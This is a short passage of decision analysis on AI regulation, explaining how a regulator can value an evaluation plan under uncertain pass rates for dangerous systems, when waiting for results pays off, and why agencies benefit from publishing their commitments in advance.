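Before ordering an evaluation, a regulator should write down what it would do after each result and calculate the value of the whole plan under every prior. In the screening example, acting on the result is better than ignoring it if x, the rate at which dangerous systems pass, is no more than about 85%. If ten deliberately dangerous systems have all failed, so that x is at most 26%, acting on the result is worth at least 5.07, compared with 3.88 for testing without screening. The regulator should then wait for the result unless the delay reduces the value by more than about 1.2. Without such a bound on x, it should spend its money on measuring how often dangerous systems pass before it screens anything else.

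An agency should not turn down free evidence just because its set of priors might widen. It can bind itself more easily than a person betting on an urn can, by publishing in advance what it will do after each result and how badly a prior must fit the evidence before the agency drops it. The commitment has to be realistic. If officials know that they could never let a system continue to testing after it failed a screening, they should evaluate the plan they would actually follow, and improve the screening before using it.

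Waiting is most useful when evidence accumulates under similar conditions, and least useful when every likely result would lead to the same decision or when the only result that could change it is the catastrophe itself.
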